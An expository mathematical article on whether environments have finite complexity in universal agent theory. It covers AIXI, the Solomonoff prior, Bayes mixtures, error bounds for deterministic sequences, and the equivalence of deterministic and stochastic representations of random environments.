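# Do environments have finite complexity? Deterministic and stochastic environments in the theory of universal agents

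## Agents, environments and what finite complexity means

Universal agent theory is the mathematical study of agents that must learn to act well in environments of which they have no prior knowledge. Its central object is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI combines decision theory with a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Following Solomonoff, it considers every explanation that a computer could run and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then uses the resulting probabilities to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, and researchers treat it as a standard of comparison for agents that do run.

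The theory's main results assume that the environment has finite complexity, where complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The known limit on the total error Solomonoff's method makes over all time is proportional to this length, so there is no limit if the complexity is infinite. "The environment has finite complexity" can mean several things, which are no longer equivalent once the environment involves chance.

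### The exchange of actions and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r_k. Cycle k+1 then begins. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. Rewards may be scarce. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 or −1 at the end of a game and 0 after every other move. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history. The only restriction on the order of events is that a percept may not depend on future actions.

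In a deterministic environment, the history and the current action determine the next percept. A lamp with a button is a simple example. The agent can press the button or wait, and it then sees whether the lamp is on. Pressing turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, while waiting leaves it unchanged. Anyone who knows the starting state and the sequence of actions can predict every percept.

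In a stochastic environment the history and the action fix only a probability distribution, μ, over the next percept. A slot machine with two levers will serve as an example: the left lever pays one coin with probability 0.3, the right lever with probability 0.6. Someone who has taken the machine apart and knows both numbers still cannot tell what the next pull will bring. Hutter allows two readings of μ. Either the environment really does behave randomly, or it is deterministic and the probabilities express somebody's incomplete information about it. (Mixed cases are possible too.)

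Much of the theory is easier to state for pure prediction, where the agent's actions have no effect and the environment produces symbols x_1, x_2 and so on. The string x_1:n consists of the first n symbols. The definitions below use this setting, and the versions for agents add the actions as an extra input.

### Measuring complexity by program length

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite set of rules working on an unlimited memory tape. A universal Turing machine, U, can simulate any other Turing machine, given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two thousand-digit numbers. One is a thousand 9s, which a short loop can print. The other is random, and the shortest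 program for it has to contain the digits themselves because they have no structure that a shorter program could exploit.

A program that must halt cannot print an endless sequence, so the theory also uses monotone machines, which read their program once from left to right and write their output the same way, never erasing a symbol. Such a machine can run forever, and what it has written so far remains valid. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. For a string of n zeros, a halting program must encode n, so K rises slowly as n grows. On a monotone machine, one program that prints zeros forever works for every n, so Km never exceeds that program's length. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on AIXI and related agents, that Km(x) is never more than K(x) plus a fixed constant.

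Both quantities describe strings, but we can define the complexity of an environment by applying the same idea to its rule. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest code for a Turing machine that computes it. When the function is an environment's probability distribution μ, this length is K(μ), the environment complexity.

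All these lengths depend on the choice of U. A program for one universal machine can be run on another by adding an interpreter, a program that makes the second machine behave like the first. The same interpreter works for every string, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The constant can be large. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any string, however intricate, has complexity 1 on a universal machine designed with that string built into the hardware. They would like to admit only "natural" machines, which have no such bias, but they concede that attempts to define "natural" are circular. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight.

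The choice of universal machine does not affect whether an environment's complexity is finite. Switching machines changes the complexity by at most a constant, so an environment with finite complexity on one universal machine has finite complexity on all of them. The exact number of bits does depend on the machine.

Every finite string has finite complexity, because a program can contain the whole string and print it. An assumption of finite complexity can therefore exclude something only if it is about an infinite object, such as an endless stream of percepts or a rule that covers histories of every length.

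### The universal prior and the Bayes mixture

Feed a universal monotone machine with random bits, one fair coin flip for each bit of program it reads. Most of what results will be rubbish, but every string has some probability of appearing at the start of the output. That probability is the universal prior:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and a program is minimal if it would no longer produce x with any bits cut off its end. The exponent comes from the coin, which produces any given sequence of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). Each additional bit halves a program's contribution, so strings that have a short program receive most of the weight.

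M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs stop producing output. For example, suppose a machine reads one random bit, then prints zeros forever if the bit is 0 and loops forever without printing anything if the bit is 1. The empty string has probability 1, since every output begins with it, but the string "0" has probability 1/2 and the string "1" has probability 0. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that there is no next symbol. A semimeasure is a function ν that allows for this missing probability. It requires that ν of the empty string be at most 1, and that ν(x) be at least the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. If both conditions hold with equality for every x, ν is an ordinary probability measure.

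M's second defect is that no program computes its values. A program can only approximate M(x) from below, by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and adding up the weight of those that have printed x so far. The estimate rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far below M(x) it is at any stage. Functions that some machine can approximate in this way are usually called lower semicomputable, as in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011).

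The Bayes mixture ξ reaches nearly the same place by another road. It takes all lower semicomputable semimeasures as hypotheses about the source of the data and averages them, with a weight for each that falls with its complexity:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν.

Leike explains that these hypotheses can be listed because they correspond to the monotone machines, which can be listed. The weights add up to at most one. For sequence prediction, M and ξ agree up to a multiplicative constant, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates, although M looks like an average over deterministic programs and ξ like an average over stochastic environments.

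The mixture has a property called dominance: if μ is one of its hypotheses, then ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x, because μ's own term in the sum is that large and no other term is negative. A forecaster who uses ξ without knowing that μ is the true environment therefore gives the actual data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that a forecaster who knew μ would give them, and this factor does not shrink as the data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter use its logarithm to derive an upper bound of K(μ) · ln 2 on how far the predictions of ξ can stray from those of μ. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 69. An environment with no program has zero weight in the mixture, so the argument gives no bound for it.

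### AIXI in one line

AIXI puts a version of this prior inside a decision rule. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as a single formula for the action in cycle k, given a lifetime of m cycles:

a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents a possible environment. The condition under the last sum, U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m, admits only programs that turn the given actions into exactly the given percepts. Since these include the percepts the agent has already received, any program that contradicts the history is eliminated, and this is all the learning that AIXI does. The term 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q, gives shorter programs more weight among those that remain.

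The bracket [r_k + … + r_m] is the reward from now to the end of life. Each sum over o and r averages across the percepts that might arrive, and each max picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because later choices can take account of what the agent sees in the meantime, much as a chess player plans a reply for each move the opponent might make. The arg max at the front selects the action that begins the best plan. (The weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action wins.)

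For example, suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs fit the history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a 12-bit program gives the reverse. Going left scores 2^(−10), about 0.00098, and going right scores 2^(−12), about 0.00024, so AIXI goes left. If there were another cycle and going left had earned a reward of 0, the 10-bit program would no longer fit the history and AIXI would then go right.

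Hutter's formula needs a fixed lifetime m. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also covers an agent that lives forever and gives later rewards less weight, using a discount function with a finite sum. This version matters for questions about histories that grow without end.

AIXI allows for a random world, even though every program q in its formula is deterministic. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, assumes only that some computable but unknown probability distribution generates the environment. Hutter holds that the formula already covers noisy environments because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The sum over deterministic programs therefore represents the agent's uncertainty. In a LessWrong thread about aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the world itself, as opposed to ignorance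 about it), the first poster infers from the deterministic programs that AIXI assumes a deterministic world, and asks what would follow if that assumption failed.

### What "finite complexity" can mean

There are at least four positions that someone might have in mind when affirming or denying that an environment has finite complexity.

| Position | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable stream | A finite program that, given the actions, prints every percept | The lamp with a button |
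| Computable probabilities | A finite program that calculates the probability of each percept to any desired precision | The slot machine |
| Probabilities approximable from below | A finite program whose estimates rise towards the probabilities, with no indication of how close they are | The universal prior M, taken as a source of data |
| No program | None of these | A coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate |

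The positions are nested. A computable stream is a special case of computable probabilities in which every probability is 0 or 1, and a program that computes probabilities can also estimate them from below. The converses do not hold without a further condition.

An environment's probabilities can be easy to compute even when no program can print the stream it produces. Suppose an environment flips a fair coin in every cycle and shows the result, whatever the agent does. Any particular string of n flips has probability 2^(−n), and a one-line program computes that, so K(μ) is a small constant. A program that prints the flips themselves usually has to be much longer. There are 2^1000 possible strings of a thousand flips and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that short. Each infinite sequence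 of flips has probability zero, and there are only countably many programs, so the sequences that programs can print have total probability zero. With probability one, then, no finite program prints the infinite sequence the coin produces.

Two different quantities are called complexity here. Environment complexity, K(μ), is the complexity of the environment's rule. History complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces what actually happened, including the noise. After a million flips of the fair coin, the history will almost certainly need about a million bits, and after two million flips about two million, while K(μ) stays the same. In a deterministic environment, the program q that runs the environment also prints the percepts, so their monotone complexity cannot exceed the length of q, however long the history.

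That last statement holds only if q receives the actions as input. The lamp is a simple environment, but an agent that flips a coin to decide whether to press the button will produce a record of on and off that no short program can print. The complexity in that record comes from the agent. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. To tell whether a history is complex because of the environment, one has to look at the complexity of the percepts given the actions.

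The difference between computing probabilities and approximating them from below is smaller than the table suggests. If an environment never stops producing output, the probabilities of all strings of length n add up to exactly one. Subtracting the lower estimates for all the other strings from one then gives an upper estimate for the string of interest, and the upper and lower estimates converge on the true value. So if a program can approximate such an environment's probabilities from below, they are computable. The wider class adds only environments that may stop. Rathmanner and Hutter use it for technical convenience, because it contains ξ, an infinite sum that a program can only approximate from below.

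The biased coin in the last row is not an exotic case. If its bias were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability that some program computes it would be zero, because there are uncountably many numbers in that interval and only countably many programs. The computable numbers are dense in the interval, though, so a computable coin can approximate the true one to any desired accuracy. It is not obvious whether such an approximation is good enough for the theory, since that depends on how fast small errors in the odds add up over an infinite history.

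An environment can have finite complexity without being simple. One that endlessly repeats a list of a billion random bits has a complexity of about a billion bits, and a bound of that size is of little use to an agent that runs for only a thousand cycles. Because finite complexity can be arbitrarily large, no finite history can refute the assumption that an environment has it. For any history, some program contains a verbatim record of it and continues in any way one pleases. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that such a hypothesis starts with a tiny weight, because it must be at least as complex as the data it contains, but it remains a possible environment. The case for or against finite complexity therefore has to rest on something other than the data in hand, such as the character of physical law or the usefulness of the resulting theory.

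*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a computable environment among AIXI's core assumptions, but opinions about this assumption differ. Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, a condition statisticians call realizability. They consider it "rather weak" here because the class of hypotheses is so large. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and hold that every physical system we know of is computable, provided that the machine can use a truly random source where quantum mechanics requires one. With such a source, the environment's output need not be computable, but its probabilities still are. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a less optimistic position as the establishment view among Bayesians, that any justification of inductive inference is conditional on prior assumptions and that no prior is universal.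 On that view, the size of the class doesn't matter, since even a very large class is an assumption.

The dispute cannot be resolved until it is clear which of the four positions is at stake. If the guarantees needed a computable stream, the theory would not cover a world with even a single fair coin. If they need only computable probabilities, the coin is not a problem, and the doubtful cases are biases that no program can calculate, laws of nature that no machine can simulate, and environments that contain the agent itself. We therefore need to establish which claim each guarantee requires, for prediction and for action, and whether that claim is believable.

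## Deterministic environments: why the number of errors is finite

The simplest guarantee in the theory covers pure prediction of a computable stream, the first of the four positions. A finite program prints an endless sequence α, and a predictor without access to the program receives the symbols one at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. In this setting, Sterkenburg would call a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct predictions on every computable sequence. The Bayes mixture ξ does this, and its total error over all time is finite.

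Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states the result for any mixture that gives α a positive weight w:

Σ [1 − ξ(α_t | α_<t)] ≤ ln(1/w), summed over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here α_<t is the first t − 1 symbols, and ξ(α_t | α_<t) is the probability that the mixture assigns to the actual next symbol given those symbols. If that probability is 0.9, the step adds 0.1 to the sum. Let μ be the environment that produces α with certainty. Under the universal prior, w is 2^(−K(μ)), so the right-hand side is again K(μ) · ln 2.

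### The proof

Since μ gives every beginning of α probability 1, dominance means that ξ(α_1:n) ≥ w for every n. The mixture's probability for the history may shrink as the history gets longer, but never below w.

The chain rule splits that probability into single steps:

ξ(α_1:n) = ξ(α_1) · ξ(α_2 | α_1) · … · ξ(α_n | α_<n)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The values of −ln ξ(α_t | α_<t) for the first n steps add up to −ln ξ(α_1:n), which is at most ln(1/w).

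Hutter gets from logarithms back to probabilities with the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p, which holds for every probability p above 0. (At p = 0.9 the two sides are 0.1 and 0.105; at p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.693.) Replacing each −ln p with 1 − p, which is never larger, shows that the sum of 1 − p over the first n steps is at most ln(1/w). This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

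The result follows almost entirely from dominance. A product of infinitely many factors, none greater than one, can stay above w only if the factors approach one.

The universal prior M satisfies the same kind of bound. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* obtains the dominance step by reducing the sum that defines M to the term for the shortest program that prints x, which gives M(x) ≥ 2^(−Km(x)). The total error over the first n symbols is then at most Km(x_1:n) · ln 2, which stays bounded if the sequence is computable.

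Hutter draws a second conclusion from dominance. As n grows, ξ(α_1:n) never increases and never falls below w, so it converges to some value c greater than zero. At step t, the mixture assigns the symbols from t to n the probability ξ(α_1:n)/ξ(α_1:t−1), which approaches c/c = 1 for large t. The mixture therefore comes to assign probability close to 1 to the whole remaining sequence, however far ahead one looks, as well as to the next symbol.

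### Counting the errors

Counting errors requires a rule for turning probabilities into guesses. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* defines a predictor for binary sequences that always guesses the more likely symbol. Whenever this predictor is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so that step at least halves the probability of the history. After E errors, the history's probability ξ(α_1:n) is therefore at most 2^(−E). By dominance, it is also at least 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the environment, so E cannot exceed K.

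One can also bound the errors by tracking the programs, which drop out when they contradict the history. When the predictor guesses wrong, the programs that survive had at most half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and never drops out, so the total weight can halve at most K times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives this as the intuition for why the bound is proportional to K and not exponential in it.

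If K = 100, the program is about as long as a dozen characters of text. When the predictor gives the true symbol probability p, that step uses up −log₂ p of the 100 bits. The sum of 1 − p over all steps is therefore at most 69.3, and the predictor makes at most about 100 errors, however long the history is. The table shows three ways a sequence could use all 100 bits.

| Probability of the true symbol | Bits used per step | Number of such steps | Sum of 1 − p | Errors |
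|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 100 | 50 | up to 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 6,897 | 69.0 | 0 |

The middle row has the most errors because an error lowers the mixture's probability for the sequence least when the two symbols are tied. In the last row, the predictor makes no errors, yet the sum of 1 − p almost reaches its limit. The limit of 69.3 on this sum and the limit of 100 on errors therefore apply to different quantities. A guesser who picks each symbol at random with the mixture's own probabilities errs with probability 1 − p at each step, so its expected number of errors is at most 69.3. For the likelier-symbol predictor, the sum gives only a weaker limit of 138 errors, since each error adds at least 1/2 to it. Hutter's general theorem, which also covers random environments, gives the same limit, 2K · ln 2, when applied to a computable sequence.

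No method can make far fewer than K errors on all sequences. Any guess for one of the first k bits is wrong on half of the sequences that consist of k arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever, so a predictor makes k/2 errors on average. Most of these sequences have a complexity of roughly k. Chernov and colleagues explain that the predictor can learn at most one bit about its environment from each binary symbol. Choosing different weights would not help much either, since Hutter shows that any other prior with a short program improves the bound by no more than a constant.

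No computer can run a predictor with this guarantee. Given any predictor that does run, we can write a program that repeatedly works out the predictor's next guess and prints the opposite symbol. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. (On this sequence, the mixture makes only about as many errors as there are bits in the predictor's program, plus a constant.) *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) seeks predictors that run in polynomial time and make a number of errors of order m times a power of log n, where n is the length of the sequence and m is a more tractable measure of its complexity. This bound still grows with n, though slowly, and applies to a much narrower range of sequences.

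### When the errors come

The total number of errors is finite, but they can come at any time. Chernov and colleagues use a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. For the first l steps, it matches an endless sequence of zeros. By then M gives a 1 a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)), so the predictor loses about K(l) bits at the step where the sequence switches. The number l can be enormous and still have a short description. Ten to the power of a billion takes only a few symbols to write, so an environment of quite modest complexity can switch at a time that no actual predictor will reach.

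There is also no way to tell that the last error has passed. No program computes K, so the predictor cannot compute how many bits it started with. Even someone who knew that K was 100 and had counted 60 errors could not conclude that 40 more would follow. Some of the other 40 bits may have been used on steps where the prediction was correct but not certain, and others may never be used.

The bound limits how often the mixture can assign the true symbol a probability well below 1. If the sum of 1 − p is at most 69.3, then 1 − p can exceed 0.01 at no more than 6,931 steps. In a history of a million symbols, the mixture therefore assigns the true symbol a probability of at least 99% at more than 99.3% of steps, though the bound doesn't guarantee that the next step is one of them.

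Past data can also tighten the limit on future errors. Chernov and colleagues prove that, after l symbols, the total still to come is at most about [K(μ | x_1:l) + K(l)] · ln 2, where K(μ | x_1:l) is the complexity of the environment given the history. In their example, each symbol is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and the same picture appears at every step. A patternless picture has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, even though a sensible person would expect a repeat after seeing a few copies. Given the first picture, the program only has to repeat it, and the new bound shrinks to a small constant. The improvement is slight for a binary sequence whose early symbols reveal little about the rest, like the zeros that turn into ones.

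### Why the bound for a single step is weak

For someone who has seen n − 1 symbols and must bet on the next, a limit on the total is of little use. Hutter (2007) reports that he could derive essentially only one bound for a single step. Up to constant factors, the probability of a wrong symbol at step n satisfies

2^(−K(n)) ≤ M(wrong symbol at n | x_<n) ≤ 2^(2Km(x_1:n) − K(n))

The lower limit comes from programs that print the history correctly until step n and then print the wrong symbol. Any program that prints the history can be turned into one of these by adding an instruction, which needs about K(n) bits to specify n. The altered program therefore has about 2^(−K(n)) times the weight of the original, so the mixture never becomes completely certain of the next symbol.

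The upper limit comes from the strings that follow the true sequence for n − 1 symbols and then go wrong at the nth, one string for each n. None of these strings begins with another, so their probabilities under M add up to at most one. With a program for the true sequence, one can approximate these probabilities from below, and a standard coding result then limits the nth to about 2^(Km − K(n)). Dividing by the probability of the history, which may be as small as 2^(−Km), introduces the second Km in the exponent.

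With Km = 100, the upper limit is 2^(200 − K(n)), which is below one only if the complexity K(n) is more than 200 bits. Since K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n, n must be at least roughly 2^185, or 5 × 10^55. For comparison, the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even above 2^185, the limit is not below one for numbers with short descriptions, such as 2^1000.

It does better for very simple sequences. If every symbol so far has been 1, Km is a small constant and the two limits agree, so M(0 | 1^n) is about 2^(−K(n)). For most n this is no more than about 1/n, which is comparable to Laplace's classical estimate. He took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days and put the probability that it would fail to rise on the next at 1 in 1,826,215. But M gives higher probabilities of failure at what Hutter calls magic numbers. The sun is more likely to fail to rise on day 2^20 than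 on an ordinary day near it, because 2^20 is easier to specify. Hutter admits that this looks odd but finds it "not completely absurd", and he mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. The total bound limits how often such spikes can be large.

### Sequences without a finite program

These results depend on a program for the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which only some positions follow a computable pattern. An example is 00 11 00 00 11, where every second bit repeats the one before it and the others may be arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had earlier shown that M's error probability on the repeated bits tends to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some computable patterns, the sum of M's error probabilities over the positions that the pattern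 fixes is infinite.

The squares of the error probabilities do have a finite sum, which is a weaker property than a finite sum of the probabilities themselves. For example, the squares of the terms 1/n add up to about 1.64, but the terms have no finite sum. A predictor that picks the likelier bit still makes finitely many errors at the patterned positions, because each error adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares. However, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's limit on that sum is exponential in the length of the pattern's program. The limit for a 100-bit pattern might then be on the order of 2^100 errors, compared with 100 for a fully computable sequence of the same complexity.

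If no finite program prints the sequence, its weight among the deterministic environments is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. The bound for M still holds at every n, so the total error over the first n symbols is at most Km(x_1:n) · ln 2. But Km(x_1:n) grows without limit, because if it stayed below some number c, one of the finitely many programs shorter than c would print arbitrarily long beginnings of the sequence, and hence all of it.

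For a million flips of a fair coin, Km is almost certainly close to a million, so the bound is about 693,000. A forecaster who gives each side a probability of 1/2 on every flip has a total error of only 500,000, and nobody can do better on average. The bound is therefore useless here. The deterministic argument covers only programs that print the flips themselves and leaves out the short program that computes their probabilities.

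## Two ways to represent randomness, and why they agree

AIXI can represent a stochastic world even though the last sum in its formula runs over deterministic programs, which is commonly taken to mean that it assumes a deterministic one. A monotone machine can read a program's first bits as a description of what to do, and then use the rest as a supply of random numbers.

The simplest case is a machine that copies its input to its output. Suppose describing this machine to a universal machine takes 20 bits. The description followed by any n-bit string x is then a program of length 20 + n that prints x, so it adds 2^(−20) · 2^(−n) to M(x). Each program is deterministic, but there is one for every n-bit string, and they all have the same weight. Together they give exactly the same predictions as a model of a fair coin.

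To simulate a coin with 30% heads, a machine can compare its input bits with the binary digits of 0.3, which is 0.0100110011…, until it finds a position where they differ. If the input has a 0 where 0.3 has a 1, the input represents a number below 0.3 and the machine prints heads. Otherwise it prints tails. It uses fresh input bits for each flip. With random input, the probability of heads is 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 0.3. Any particular input determines every flip, and 30% is the share of inputs that lead to heads on a given flip.

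In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a cat is behind one of two doors and a dog is behind the other, and you are 60% confident that the cat is behind the first. Neither possible arrangement involves chance, but you forecast a cat behind the first door with probability 0.6. They say that stochastic environments lie, roughly speaking, in the convex hull of the deterministic ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

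### The equivalence theorem

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, turn this picture into a theorem. They begin with the way a universal machine U reads its programs. Every program that produces output consists of a code I(i), which identifies the i-th monotone machine T_i, and an input p for that machine. No code is the beginning of another, so U can tell where the code ends. The program's length is ℓ(I(i)) + ℓ(p), and its weight is therefore the product of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) and 2^(−ℓ(p)). Grouping the programs by machine gives

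M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · λ_i(x), summed over all monotone machines T_i,

where λ_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the minimal inputs p that make the output of T_i begin with x. This is the probability that T_i prints x first when its input consists of fair coin flips.

The proof then uses Leonid Levin's result that, as i runs over all monotone machines, λ_i runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. No code is a prefix of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) add up to at most one. The right-hand side is therefore a Bayes mixture over stochastic environments, although the left-hand side is a sum over deterministic programs.

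The converse also holds. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter take any Bayes mixture over these semimeasures whose weights a program can approximate from below, and build a universal machine for which M is that mixture. They split each weight into powers of 1/2 and give the corresponding machine a code for each power. A machine with weight 3/8, for example, gets one code of 2 bits and another of 3 bits, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The two constructions therefore produce exactly the same set of priors, except that M gives the empty string probability 1 and a mixture gives it slightly less. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two agree up to a constant factor. On one fixed universal machine, M can still differ by a bounded factor from the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), because I(i) need not be the shortest description of its semimeasure.

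The grouping also shows that learning works the same way in both representations. In the deterministic picture, a program drops out as soon as it contradicts the history. In the stochastic picture, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability it gave to what happened. These are the same calculation, because λ_i(x) is the share of T_i's random inputs that are consistent with the history x.

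Prediction alone does not require such a close match, because the convergence proofs use only dominance. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter show that some dominant semimeasures are not Bayes mixtures of this kind. They change a dominant semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. No universal mixture has this property, because it always assigns some probability to the output stopping. This is because, for any program that prints n bits, there is another, about K(n) bits longer, that runs it until the nth bit and then halts.

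The result also does not depend on using a fair coin to supply the input. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proves that any computable source of random bits, such as the 30% coin, yields the same class of priors, given suitable universal machines, as long as the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Hutter's justification of the universal prior M does use the fair coin. He pads all programs to a common length and treats them as equally likely, which favors short programs because they can be padded in more ways. If an unfair coin leads to the same priors, treating padded programs as equally likely is a less secure justification for those priors than it first appears.

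### Environments that respond to actions

AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as a second input, and they can use random bits in the same way. To represent the slot machine with two levers, a program can take a random number between 0 and 1 from its supply of bits in each cycle. It pays for the left lever if the number is below 0.3, and for the right lever if it is below 0.6. Once the bits are fixed, what each lever would pay in every cycle is fixed too, so the environment is deterministic. Averaging over the bits recovers the stochastic slot machine.

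Another program could draw a separate number for each lever. The two programs differ in how the two levers' payouts are correlated, but the agent pulls only one lever per cycle, so the probability of each payout it sees is the same under both. A stochastic environment therefore has many deterministic representations, and the agent cannot tell them apart from its experience.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's formula in its stochastic form. The planning part stays as it was, and the sum over deterministic programs at the end becomes

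Σ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(o_1r_1…o_mr_m | a_1…a_m), summed over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures ρ.

"Chronological" means that an action cannot change the probability of an earlier percept. ρ gives the probabilities of percepts given the actions, which the agent chooses. It is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out.

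If the two representations agreed only to within a constant factor, the ratio between them could vary from one possible future to another and change which action has the highest expected reward. Grouping the programs by machine avoids this because the resulting mixture exactly equals the original sum. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) concludes that acting on beliefs about computable deterministic environments is identical to acting on beliefs about a much larger set of environments that includes random ones.

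Chronological semimeasures generally correspond to ordinary semimeasures, but this correspondence does not seem to hold when both must be lower semicomputable (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The paper defines its universal mixture directly, using a universal machine that reads the actions only up to time t before it produces the percept for time t. Dominance must then hold for each sequence of actions.

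### The guarantee for random sources

When the source is random, even a forecaster who knows μ will often be surprised, so the total error of ξ has no finite limit. What can be finite is the total distance between the forecasts of ξ and those of μ. Veness and colleagues prove that, for every sequence of actions,

Σ E[Σ (μ(x | history) − ξ(x | history))²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The outer sum runs over all steps and the inner sum over the possible next percepts x. E is the average over histories, weighted by their probability under μ.

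The proof has the same structure as the deterministic one. At each step, the relative entropy of the two forecasts is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of μ's probability for the next percept divided by ξ's. By a standard inequality, this is at least the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts. By the chain rule, the relative entropies of the first n steps add up to the average of ln(μ/ξ) for the whole history. By dominance, this total is at most ln(1/w), or K(μ) · ln 2 under the universal prior. If μ is deterministic, it gives the true history probability 1, so ln(μ/ξ) reduces to the −ln ξ of the earlier proof.

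Because the theorem also covers chance, it limits the sum of the squared differences, not the sum of the differences themselves. With two possible symbols, a difference of δ in the forecast adds 2δ² to the sum. If K(μ) = 100, the limit is 69.3, so the difference can exceed 0.1 at no more than 3,466 steps on average, and 0.01 at no more than about 347,000.

A commenter on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a blog post about induction with limited resources, proposes a bet to exploit this weakness. On every flip of a fair coin, the predictor can accept or decline a bet that gains 1 point for heads and loses 1.000001 points for tails. The commenter suspects that it would accept this losing bet infinitely often. The theorem rules that out for a fixed bet. The predictor accepts only when its probability for heads is too high by at least 0.00000025, and with K(μ) = 100 this can happen on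 average at no more than about 5.5 × 10^14 flips. The argument fails if someone keeps shrinking the extra loss on tails as the predictor improves, because infinitely many ever-smaller errors can have squares with a finite sum.

A bound on the average might still allow large errors on rare histories. Hutter therefore cites a stronger result for a related measure of distance, the sum of (√ξ − √μ)² over the possible next symbols. The total of this distance over all steps is also at most ln(1/w) on average, and the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For K(μ) = 100, the probability of a total above 89.3 is less than 1 in 20,000. With probability one, ξ's forecasts converge to those of μ, both for the next symbol and for longer stretches of the future.

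### From forecasts to losses

Good probabilities are useful because they lead to good decisions. Hutter assigns each combination of prediction and outcome a loss between 0 and 1, and considers a predictor that minimises its expected loss under ξ. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.2 whatever the weather, and getting wet has a loss of 1. The predictor then takes the umbrella whenever it gives rain a probability above 0.2. Counting errors is the special case in which a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0.

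Let L_ξ be this predictor's expected total loss over the first n steps, and L_μ the expected loss of a predictor that knows μ, which no method can beat. Hutter proves that

√L_ξ − √L_μ ≤ √(2 ln(1/w))

Moving √L_μ to the other side and squaring gives a limit on the loss itself:

L_ξ ≤ L_μ + 2√(2 ln(1/w) · L_μ) + 2 ln(1/w)

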